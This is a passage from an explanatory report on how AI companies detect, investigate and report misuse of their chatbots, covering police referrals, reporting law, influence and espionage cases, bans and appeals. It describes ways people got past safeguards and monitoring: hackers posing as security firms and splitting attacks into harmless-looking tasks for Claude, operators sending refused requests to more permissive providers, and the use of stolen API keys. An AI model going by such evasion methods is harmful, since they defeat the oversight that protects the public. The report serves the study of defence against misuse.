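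OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral must have come before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

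The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, it should change its practice. A message such as "Yes, tomorrow" could be about a dentist appointment or a murder, depending on what the chatbot had just asked. The replies would also show whether the chatbot encouraged him.

Anthropic publishes even less about its referrals. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from police but leaves out cases the company reports on its own initiative, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

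OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. To let readers judge OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, the report would need to include the number of cases that specialists investigated, the share they referred, and what the police found. It should also list known attacks by users whom the company had reviewed but not referred, a list that would have included the Tumbler Ridge attack.

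### Measures short of a referral

Some cases that are too weak to refer to the police may still justify other action. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July it has told parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes both measures. In April OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support.

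A worried relative can do less damage than an armed officer, and may know whether the user is writing fiction. But telling the family is not always safe. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and stepbrother, and the Brazilian man's alleged target was his own child. Before contacting a relative, reviewers should check the conversation for signs that the relative is in danger.

### The argument over a duty to report

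Several victims of the shooting and their families have sued OpenAI. British Columbia has announced that it will also take legal action over OpenAI's failure to alert police, according to *BC to pursue legal action against OpenAI* (Matabalan, 2026). The province's premier, David Eby, called Altman's apology "grossly insufficient". *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Eby wants a single national threshold for telling the police about a user. Each company currently sets its own.

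The best argument for a legal duty to tell the police is that a company has the wrong incentives. It knows things about a dangerous user that nobody else knows, but strangers suffer if it stays silent. In June 2025, managers could overrule the employees who wanted to call the police, and if the shooting hadn't happened, the public would probably never have heard about it. With a legal duty in place, those employees could have cited the law when they argued for calling.

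But the duty would have to be stricter than the old rule to make a difference. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. If Parliament had copied "credible and imminent" into law, OpenAI could have made the same decision without breaking it. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", but that phrase does not set a threshold.

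Laidlaw also called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), and the fourth row of the example shows why. She favours a narrowly drafted law that protects users' privacy but requires companies to report when they are deeply concerned about safety.

Civil-liberties groups worry about how companies would respond to a broad duty. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and heavy penalties give AI companies every incentive to avoid breaking the law. For referrals, the easiest way to be safe would be to report anything doubtful. The company would risk a fine for each case it missed, while the users it wrongly reported would suffer most of the harm from its caution. A law could reduce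 this problem by defining the threshold for referral precisely and making companies publish how many of their referrals turn out to be groundless.

Privacy is another concern. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, points out that bringing AI platforms under online-safety law means dealing with much more intimate material. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued that Canada's earlier online harms bill was the wrong model for chatbots. He was responding to reports that Solomon might press companies to tell the police more often about risks in private chats.

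The people most likely to fall silent may be those who need help. After the Florida arrest, the sheriff warned users that they are "never truly anonymous". That warning may deter someone planning an attack, but it may equally deter a new mother from mentioning intrusive thoughts about hurting her baby. Such thoughts are a known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them are often horrified by them. In a transcript, they could look like a threat with a named victim. A police visit could frighten her away from seeking treatment, which is a good reason to have a clinician read such cases before anyone refers them to the police.

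OpenAI said in 2025 that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a suicidal user may not know that. When a conversation turns to suicide or violence, it would help if ChatGPT explained who might read it and what could lead to a report. This would make some attackers more careful, though news outlets have already reported that companies make referrals.

### What the law requires

Few laws require AI companies to warn the police about planned violence.

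| Place | Position in December 2026 | Duty to report planned violence |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill C-34 is before Parliament | None specific to AI companies |
| United States, federal law | Providers must report child sexual abuse material and may volunteer data in an emergency | No general duty |
| California and New York | Laws on companion chatbots require procedures for users with suicidal thoughts | None in these two laws |
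| European Union | The Digital Services Act applies | Yes, for hosting services |

The EU has the strictest rule. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, and the article doesn't say they must be imminent. A case like Tumbler Ridge could therefore qualify in Europe even if it didn't meet OpenAI's old threshold. But a private conversation with a chatbot may not count as hosting, particularly since the European Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine.

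The California and New York laws require operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services, which a chatbot can do automatically. A duty to report threats would need people to judge each case.

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products encourage violence or self-harm, and to have emergency measures for crises. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the maximum fine would be 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that the bill and existing criminal offences would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to the Criminal Code as well.

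Canada's Bill C-34 would not clearly have obliged OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, companies would have to describe any procedure for escalating serious risks to the police and publish how often they use it. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that the bill relies on such disclosure rather than a duty to report incidents. But if OpenAI had published its threshold for calling the police before the shooting, outside experts could have asked what it did about users who seemed dangerous but not imminently so.

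A duty to report could still come later. The bill has a section on crisis intervention, followed by one that allows regulations to specify the measures (Parliament of Canada). In early December the bill was still in committee, where Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge to defend it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the same committee that the bill leaves many issues to regulation. The threshold for calling the police may well become one of them.

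## Investigating organised misuse

A propaganda operation may use a chatbot without asking for anything that breaks a rule. An American who asks ChatGPT for a post supporting a candidate is using it legitimately. If someone working for the Chinese police asks for nearly the same post and publishes it from a fake American account, that is covert election interference. At an event in June 2026, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said the two requests look very similar to the model. A reviewer who reads only one of them would also struggle to tell which it is. Nimmo's investigators look instead at how accounts behave and who runs them.

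### From one lead to a network of accounts

Organised groups are in one respect easier to catch than lone attackers, because software has to flag only one of their accounts. Suppose it has a 1% chance of flagging any given account. If the chances are independent, its chance of flagging at least one account in a group of n is:

- 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each account has a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 25% for a group of 29 accounts and 87% for a group of 200. Reviewers who waited for a flag on each account would ban two of the 200 on average. An investigator who started from one flag and traced the rest could ban them all. If the tracing took a 40-hour week, that would be 12 minutes per account. The real advantage is probably smaller, since accounts that follow the same script tend to escape detection for the same reason.

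Investigators use several kinds of clues to connect accounts. The first three examples come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and the last from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

- Infrastructure: about 70 fake news sites looked independent but shared the same hosting, which led investigators to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.
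- Timing: on 11 September 2025, sites in that network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.
- Text: people promoting an exiled Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure, but they all gave Claude the same playbook.
- Registration details: someone had opened a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords.

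A shared bank card is another obvious link between accounts. Operators whom Anthropic connects to the Chinese company Alibaba used virtual cards and disposable email addresses to avoid being traced.

One clue is rarely enough to identify the accounts behind organised misuse. Suppose 5,000 accounts connect through the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and 50 of them belong to a fraud ring. Banning all 5,000 would remove 99 innocent accounts for every fraudulent one. Now suppose all 50 also use a distinctive prompt that only one in 1,000 ordinary accounts uses. Only the 50 and about five innocent accounts would match both clues. The second clue helps this much only if it is unrelated to the first. Colleagues in one office, for example, may share both a VPN and a prompt.

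When an account in one Chinese operation posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts in another, OpenAI decided that this did not prove a connection. Its investigators have to present their evidence to colleagues, get internal approval and try to disprove their own theory, for instance by asking whether the suspect is just a person commenting on their own country's politics. Nimmo says the investigators abandon some cases halfway.

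Banning a whole network also removes accounts that no content review would flag. A team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones had nine Claude accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic's policy in such weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the people involved. This is sensible because the team could have moved the drone work to any of the other eight accounts. But if investigators link an innocent person to a network by mistake, nothing in that person's chats will explain the ban, so the company should keep a record of the link for the person reviewing the appeal.

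### The false think tank

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts. The users who requested the posts wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told it to hide any sign in the language that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

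The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community, gave an address in Israel and claimed academics such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators then examined the institute's website, although ChatGPT had not written the articles on it. Of the 36 articles they sampled, 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a German coalition government, so the text was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

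A second operator's requests extended the case to a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. This person had ChatGPT design logos for the channels and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what they were doing. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's own accounts had few.

OpenAI banned the accounts but does not say how many there were, how it linked them or when it acted. It had looked at the website by 17 July, more than five weeks before it published the case on 25 August. The ban took away the operators' writing tool but left them with the website and the Telegram channels. Publishing the evidence may have done more damage to the operation, because it warned readers and gave other platforms a reason to act.

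Banned operators often come back. In 2024 OpenAI cut off a customer who was running what looked like hundreds of social media accounts, and the operation went quiet for about ten weeks. OpenAI (2025) also described a Russian operation, "Stop News", that returned after an earlier ban. It used several AI tools to make short videos, and its main account for Africa had 172 followers.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

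Hackers are harder to stop in time than propagandists, because a single break-in can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. The hackers claimed to work for security firms and split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them in mid-September 2025. At its peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, far more than a person could request by typing.

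The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, without waiting to understand the whole operation, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 the hackers had targeted before the first ban, which would be a better measure of how quickly its oversight worked.

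Ten days may be fast for an investigation, but attacks can succeed within hours. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, hackers went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Investigators can stop a long campaign early, but preventing the first break-in requires automatic blocking.

Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Anthropic had estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. There is now much less reason for this doubt, because Anthropic has since found criminals, activists and other spies working in much the same way. Outsiders also had to take much of the attribution to China on trust. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it could not disclose all the evidence, and its report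 contained no technical details, such as internet addresses, that others could check.

### Why the number of cases doesn't measure misuse

Companies' published cases vary widely in scale. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had tried to break into security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic did not know whether the attempt had succeeded. That August, Anthropic (2025) described extortion by hackers, a case it used to build a new classifier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) included a Cambodian romance scam that may have been defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills.

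The table lists cases that four companies published in 2025 and 2026. The Microsoft row comes from Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) and the Google row from Anthropic's September report. Both rows are only examples of those companies' work.

| Date | Company | Subject | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft | Lawsuit over a scheme to bypass safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service | 1 |
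| February 2025 | OpenAI | Romance scam from Cambodia | at least 1 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Propaganda for hire, security cameras | at least 2 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Text-message scam | at least 1 |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Extortion by hackers | at least 1 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Hacking, scams, surveillance, propaganda | 7 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Espionage | 1 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Scams, propaganda, suspicious approaches to US officials | 7 |
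| February 2026 | Anthropic | AI labs copying Claude's abilities | at least 1 |
| 2026 | Google | Attempts to copy AI models' abilities | unknown |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Propaganda about US technology policy | 2 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | False think tank | 1 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven kinds of harm, from scams to weapons | 44 |

Anthropic reported one case in November 2025 and 44 in September 2026, but these counts don't measure how much misuse of Claude grew. The November report was about a single operation, while the September one covered about eight months and included biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the 44 as its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. They are also a tiny sample, since the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone.

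The count also gives equal weight to very different operations. One of the 44 was run by a single person in Kenya who ordered political tweets in batches of 50. Another was Alibaba's alleged campaign to train its own models on Claude's reasoning, which involved over 151 million exchanges in about three months.

OpenAI's running total rose from over 40 networks in October 2025 to 61 operations in June 2026. The monthly rate rose from about two to about two and a half, but investigators had also become more productive. Nimmo recalls that a broad search for suspicious activity used to return something like 99% false positives. AI agents now search for behaviour that fits a rough description, and other agents discard the false leads. Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang finds about five potential cases waiting in the morning. Better tools could therefore explain the entire increase in the rate. If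 OpenAI halved the team, it would probably find fewer operations, and misuse of ChatGPT would appear to have fallen.

An operation's reach is more informative than the number of operations. Both companies rate propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Anthropic's September report rated eight campaigns: one in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. A Russian operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic had the widest reach. Reach can depend more on who publishes a text than on the AI that wrote it. For example, a Russian operator used a single prompt to get a batch of posts from ChatGPT. The most popular post had 155,000 views and came from an account with about 800,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account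 with about 800 followers.

Low ratings are encouraging, and Anthropic says it often catches campaigns while their operators are still preparing them. But the ratings cover only campaigns that investigators found, and a more careful operator may have reached more people undetected.

### Cases that outsiders found first

A company can learn what it misses by looking at the cases that came from outside. Two of the nine propaganda cases in Anthropic's September report began with outside tips. The research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Central African operation, and OpenAI told it about the one in Kenya. In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking campaigns that the security firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly.

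With enough cases found by outside researchers, a company could estimate the total number of operations using its chatbot, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. Suppose outside researchers independently find 20 operations, and the company's own investigators already knew about eight of them. The company would be finding about 40% of operations. If it had found 60, there would be about 150 altogether.

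This estimate would be too low for misuse that leaves no public trace. Outsiders can find propaganda because somebody has to publish it, but they would rarely notice a police force that used a chatbot to write files on dissidents. Even so, recording who found each case first would take almost no effort, and it would give readers of threat reports a rough idea of how much the investigators miss.

### Finding patterns in grouped conversations

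Analysing conversations in groups can give investigators a lead when no single conversation looks suspicious. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, is an early system of this kind.

Some of the operations in Anthropic's September report left patterns that such a system might detect. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, always in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. An analyst who saw 29 accounts requesting the same unusual batch would have good reason to investigate.

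A Chinese company's dating apps are an even better example. The company advertised them as fully human, but more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A reviewer who saw thousands of similar personas grouped together would at least have reason to ask who was running them and why.

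Investigators can't ban anyone in an anonymised group until they link it back to the accounts, so the company needs rules about who may do this and on what grounds. Hiding very small groups also makes sense, because a summary of two or three people's chats may identify them, but it would hide the Kenyan operation, which used one account.

Group sizes are also poor estimates of rare misuse because, as with flags, a small error rate across a billion conversations can produce more false cases than real ones. A company can test its system by adding invented conversations on known subjects and counting how many it puts in the right group. It should report the results for rare subjects separately, since an overall score would mostly reflect common ones such as homework and programming.

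### Traffic that investigators cannot see

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no history to search. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to look for mutations that enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and that used a zero-retention service to hide their content. The platform's developers had also used Claude through other accounts, which probably made the investigation much easier. The operator regained access within days of the bans.

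Anthropic concludes that some data retention is necessary to offer advanced biology models safely, though it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to want no retention. One compromise would be to store, for a short time, only the conversations that a classifier flags.

A developer may also see less when another company serves its model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and it was Microsoft that sued the group accused of bypassing the safeguards there. Anthropic says its scanning for child abuse images covers its "first-party services", meaning the ones it runs itself. Oversight of a model therefore depends partly on who investigates misuse on each service that offers it.

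Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can monitor it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform. In a similar case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

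Other operators divide their work among providers. The dating company used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for its few human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. The provider of the image model might have seen only portraits. The biology platform sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. A provider with strict safeguards may record less misuse because some of it has moved to other providers.

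When someone steals a customer's access, the misuse appears under the innocent customer's name. An activist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's requests were mixed in with the owners' own. Banning the owners would punish victims of theft, so investigators should cancel the stolen keys and then work out which requests came from the thief.

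### Sharing leads between companies

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. In late 2024 OpenAI found a scam centre in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT to write flirtatious comments, and told Meta. Meta took down far more than OpenAI had reported and sent back clues that led OpenAI to other scam centres. Public reports can also help. An Anthropic report led OpenAI to realise that a propaganda operation on Claude was the work of someone OpenAI had already banned.

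Sharing leads could make companies much more likely to catch organised misuse. Suppose a fraud ring uses three chatbots and each company has a 30% chance of noticing it. If the companies share every lead and can match it to their own accounts, each company's chance of catching the ring rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³).

Companies hold some details back. Anthropic's August 2025 report gave no internet addresses or prompts, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025). The September 2026 report included addresses and website names for many of its cases. Publishing them helps smaller companies that nobody thinks to contact, but the operators can also learn from them what to change. Anthropic publicly described how the dating apps had evaded the app stores' checks, but passed details such as the publishers' store identities directly to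 Apple and Google instead of publishing them. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases, because identifying the scientists could have exposed them to harm.

Sharing tips can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly connects a user to a fraud ring and others act on that finding, the user could lose several services at once without learning why. A company that receives a tip should check it against its own records before banning anyone, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's tip about Kenya.

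## Appeals, audits and published figures

Users banned by mistake can appeal, and successful appeals are among the few signs of error that AI companies make public. Anthropic has published its bans, appeals and reversals for four half-years. The latest figures are far higher than the earlier ones, but they can't show how many bans were wrong. To find that out, the company would have to recheck a random sample of its decisions.

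### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, the first period in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
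| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but reversals rose 25-fold. The share of bans that users appealed barely changed while the overturn rate rose sharply, as happened at YouTube in 2020.

Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures without explaining the jump or breaking the bans down by reason. It may have started counting more kinds of ban, but the change in its stated grounds came too early to explain the jump. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added its terms of service and its list of supported countries, and this longer list already applied to the 1.45 million bans reported for late 2025.

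User growth explains some of the increase in bans. *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported, based on US card payments, that the number of paying users had more than doubled that year. If bans had only doubled too, there would have been about three million.

The most likely explanation for the rest is a campaign against fake accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in countries where Claude isn't available. Earlier in the year, the company strengthened the classifiers that detect large-scale copying of Claude's abilities. It can now also demand identity documents from suspicious accounts and ban those that fail the check. In April a spokesperson told Business Insider that such checks applied to "a small number of cases", according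 to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

The networks that Anthropic counted in its September report are too small to explain the jump. Anthropic linked nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba, 5,380 to Moonshot, more than 1,500 to Xiaomi and 273 to Zhipu, all Chinese companies. Together, these are about 12,000, or 0.1% of the 11.4 million. If fake accounts explain the jump, nearly all of them belonged to networks that Anthropic hasn't described.

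### How many people it would take to read them

Reviewing 11.4 million banned accounts at five minutes each would take 950,000 hours. A reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week works 780 hours in half a year, so finishing in that time would take about 1,200 full-time reviewers. The next table applies the same calculation to each period and allows ten minutes for an appeal, because the reviewer also has to read the user's argument.

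| Period | Reviewers needed to read every ban | Reviewers needed to read every appeal |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 118 | 8 |
| January–June 2025 | 74 | 7 |
| July–December 2025 | 155 | 11 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,218 | 85 |

Anthropic would have needed more than a thousand extra reviewers within six months to keep reviewing every ban individually. It almost certainly didn't add that many, so software probably made most of these decisions, or people made them in bulk. Reviewing the appeals would have taken 85 people, which is more plausible but still a large team for one task.

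The calculation doesn't rule out human involvement in most bans. Suppose 95% of the banned accounts belonged to fake networks of 1,000 accounts each, and an investigator spent an hour on each network. That would take 14 people, and another 61 could review the remaining 570,000 accounts at five minutes each, so 75 people could have handled all the bans. Reviewers also don't need to read a conversation to establish that an account comes from an unsupported country.

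One banned user received a letter that mentioned automated signals "reviewed by our team to confirm the system's findings". Even if staff reviewed all 11.4 million bans, the reviews might have been cursory. At 30 seconds per account, 122 people could do the work, but they would have time only to glance at a list of warning signs. The labour estimate is most useful for bans that depend on what a user wrote, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those there were.

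### Complaints about unexplained bans

Anthropic's help page lists three reasons for banning users: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account in an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds a fourth, use by someone under 18. To appeal, a banned user has to log in and fill out a form. The Safeguards team can then investigate, though Anthropic warns on the help page that replies are slower than usual. Banned users can still export their data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

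Some users say they learned almost nothing from the process. In April 2026 about 70 people at an agricultural technology company found their accounts suspended, according to an employee who posted as alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. The emails invited each of them to appeal personally, so the employee first searched their own recent activity for a cause. They realised that the ban covered the whole company only when colleagues compared notes. They filled out the appeal form and were still waiting for an answer the next day.

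A larger wave of account bans began on 1 October. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported bans among users in Russia, including one who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so these bans may well have followed its rules.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes cases that are harder to reconcile with those rules. A Russian citizen with a four-year visa for New Zealand, where Claude is available, said Anthropic banned him as soon as he uploaded his passport. The company's policy restricts access by country, not nationality. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them.

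Similar stories appear in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. One developer lost a paid account on 3 October, appealed, and learned only that he had broken the usage policy. When he tried again, the company told him its decision was final. Another user reported being banned 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. If that is accurate, the ban can't have been about anything the user wrote to Claude.

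Nobody has verified these complaints, and a reseller of fake accounts would complain in much the same way. Most of them date from October, so they can't explain the figures for the first half of the year. But an unexplained ban makes an appeal less likely to succeed. The man in New Zealand could send a copy of his visa if he knew his location was the problem. Otherwise he has to guess why he was banned, and a reviewer may reject his appeal if he guesses wrong.

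Anthropic has good reason not to reveal how it detects resellers, since they would adapt. It could still tell users which rule they broke without revealing the method. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell users which rule their content broke and whether software was involved in the decision. This requirement wouldn't have helped most of these users, who lived outside the EU, and it is unclear whether a private chat counts as hosting.

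### What the overturn rate leaves out

The 10.6% overturn rate is a share of appealed bans, so, as with YouTube's reinstated videos, it doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. It also differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all harmless accounts that were banned. If the 42,000 reversals were the only wrongful bans, 0.4% of bans would be wrong. The false-positive rate would then be below 0.02%, using the May 2026 estimate of 245 million monthly users.

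There were probably more wrongful bans than that, because some innocent people never appeal and reviewers reject some who do. If reviewers never reinstate a guilty user, then:

- wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

The two shares in the formula are unknown. The next table tries three pairs of assumptions, all of which fit Anthropic's published figures.

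| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 58,000 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 233,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.05 million | 9% |

The highest estimate is 18 times the lowest. The share who appeal depends on what the account was worth to its owner. A programmer with months of work in a paid account will probably appeal, while someone who used the free version for recipes may open another account or switch to another chatbot. A fraudster with 5,000 accounts may not appeal either. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process may lead to further action, which could discourage some honest users as well.

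The share of appeals that succeed, called the overturn rate, depends on who reviews them. A reviewer who sees the original verdict and the software's score may defer to them. If a company rejected every appeal automatically, its overturn rate would be zero, which would look like perfect accuracy.

The appeals and reversals may not match one to one either. If people who appealed did so twice on average, the 398,000 appeals came from 199,000 people, and 21% of them got their accounts back. Some reversals may be for appeals filed in late 2025, and some appeals filed in June may still have been waiting for a decision.

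The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is therefore ambiguous. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, or it may have become better at admitting mistakes. It may also reverse a ban after receiving new evidence, such as proof of age.

### Measuring errors with a random sample

A company can remove most of this uncertainty cheaply by rechecking a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. Two people should review each case without knowing whether the user appealed.

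Suppose the judges find that 40 of 2,000 randomly chosen bans were wrong, which is 2%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples, is:

- p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found wrong and n is the sample size. The interval runs from 1.4% to 2.6%. Applied to 11.4 million bans, it gives between 158,000 and 298,000 wrongful bans, a far narrower range than appeals can provide. Reading each sampled case twice, at ten minutes per reading, would take 667 hours, or half a year's work for one person.

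Checking each language separately takes more work. If the company spread the 2,000 cases over the EU's 24 official languages, it would have about 83 in each and would probably find only one or two wrongful bans per language. Checking 2,000 cases in every language would mean reviewing 48,000, which would take about 20 people half a year. The company could start with the languages in which it has the fewest reviewers.

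Missed misuse is much harder to measure. In one week, the better detector from the earlier staffing example flags 19,500 of the chatbot company's billion conversations. It also misses 500 harmful ones, though the company doesn't know this. Judges read 1,000 of the flags and find 490 real cases. The precision is 49%, with an interval of 46–52%, which suggests that about 9,600 of the 19,500 flags are real cases.

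The company also draws 10,000 conversations that the detector did not flag. The judges read these mixed in with the flagged ones, so that they can't tell which is which and see real cases often enough to keep noticing them. They find no misuse among the unflagged conversations. However, when a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here means as many as 300,000 missed cases in a billion conversations. The company can't tell from this sample whether the detector catches all serious misuse or as little as 3% of it.

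The next table compares that check with two larger ones. The results are invented but typical of what a company missing 500 cases would find.

| Check on unflagged conversations | Missed cases found | Estimate for the whole week (95% interval) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read 10,000 | 0 | 0 (up to 300,000) | 833 hours |
| People read 3 million | 2 | 670 (80–2,400) | 250,000 hours |
| A strong model reads 50 million and people check the 520 it flags | 20 | 500 (300–770) | $500,000 and 43 hours |

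The second check would take 320 people half a year and still leave a wide interval. The third uses the token price assumed earlier. It also assumes the model catches 80% of missed cases, so the 20 it finds imply 25 in the sample. With that estimate, the company could say its detector catches about 95% of serious misuse, probably between 93% and 97%.

The 80% is the weak point of the third check, because the company would have to measure it on cases someone has already found, and these may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found. If the model catches only 40%, the company is missing 1,000 cases a week and its interval is wrong. A company that publishes such an estimate should therefore explain how it tested the model. Half a million dollars is too much to spend every week, but a large company could afford it once or twice a year.

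### What EU law makes companies report

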